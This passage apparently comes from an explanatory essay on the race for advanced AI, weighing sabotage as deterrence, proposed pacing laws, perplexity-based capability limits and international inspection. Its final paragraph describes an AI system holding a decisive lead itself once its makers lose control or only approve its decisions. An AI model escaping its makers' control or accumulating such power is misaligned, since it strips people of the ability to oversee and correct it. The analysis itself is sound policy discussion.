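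Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons works. A government can see a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards, but it must sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, perhaps without knowing how close it is. It would have no obvious moment to attack if progress were gradual, and it might not notice an abrupt advance in time. Sabotage may also cause little delay, because a company that saves a copy of its model every day loses only a day's training when someone corrupts the latest version. Destroying the computers would cause a longer delay but would risk war.

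Supporters of sabotage as a deterrent can fairly argue that the largest data centres use too much electricity to hide easily, and that even an uncertain threat may discourage a reckless race. Sabotage could therefore plausibly delay a project that depends on a few enormous sites, but it is a much weaker threat against work that a state can spread over many small ones. As with preventive war in the 1940s, an attack would also leave the scientists' knowledge intact.

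### Agreed limits

Governments and companies could instead agree to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but he proposed a law to slow development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

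The wait is aimed at self-acceleration, the process most likely to turn a short lead into a decisive one. But an American law would not bind Chinese companies. If the lead is four months and rivals keep working, a 90-day wait uses up about three-quarters of it, and a second wait would put the rivals ahead. The lead would shrink less if rivals get much of their progress from American models, because a delay would then slow them too.

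On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

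Unlike vague promises, perplexity gives the parties a number to negotiate over. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in December that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought a perplexity limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became better at planning or hacking.

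Any such agreement between countries would need inspectors, as the Baruch Plan did in 1946. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use more easily than they could judge what a program can do. The race is close now, which may help, because a leader only a few months ahead would give up less by agreeing to equality than the United States would have in 1946. But that leader would also have more to fear from a rival that cheats.

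### Who would hold the lead

A private company might gain a decisive lead before any government does, because companies do most of the work on advanced AI. Pruet and colleagues estimate that private spending on advanced AI now probably exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. A company with such a lead would still have no army, and its data centres would be on territory that a government controls. That government could buy the company's services, regulate it or take it over. How much the government gained would depend partly on how long officials took to turn commercial computers to national use, and Pruet and colleagues think governments should measure this delay.

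A government or company with a lead might not use it. Truman did not use the nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, and a company with customers around the world has good commercial reasons to avoid a war. But a short lead creates pressure to act before it disappears, and some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union on those grounds. The holder could also use the time defensively, by repairing its own networks or negotiating limits while it still had something to offer. A rival might not be able to tell these preparations from preparations for an attack.

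An AI system would hold the lead itself if its makers could no longer control it, or if they relied on its advice so completely that they only approved its decisions. A president's or chief executive's restraint would then protect nobody. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count a rival's loss of control over its AI among the dangers that could justify sabotage, so a trailing state might attack the leading state even if it trusted that state's intentions.
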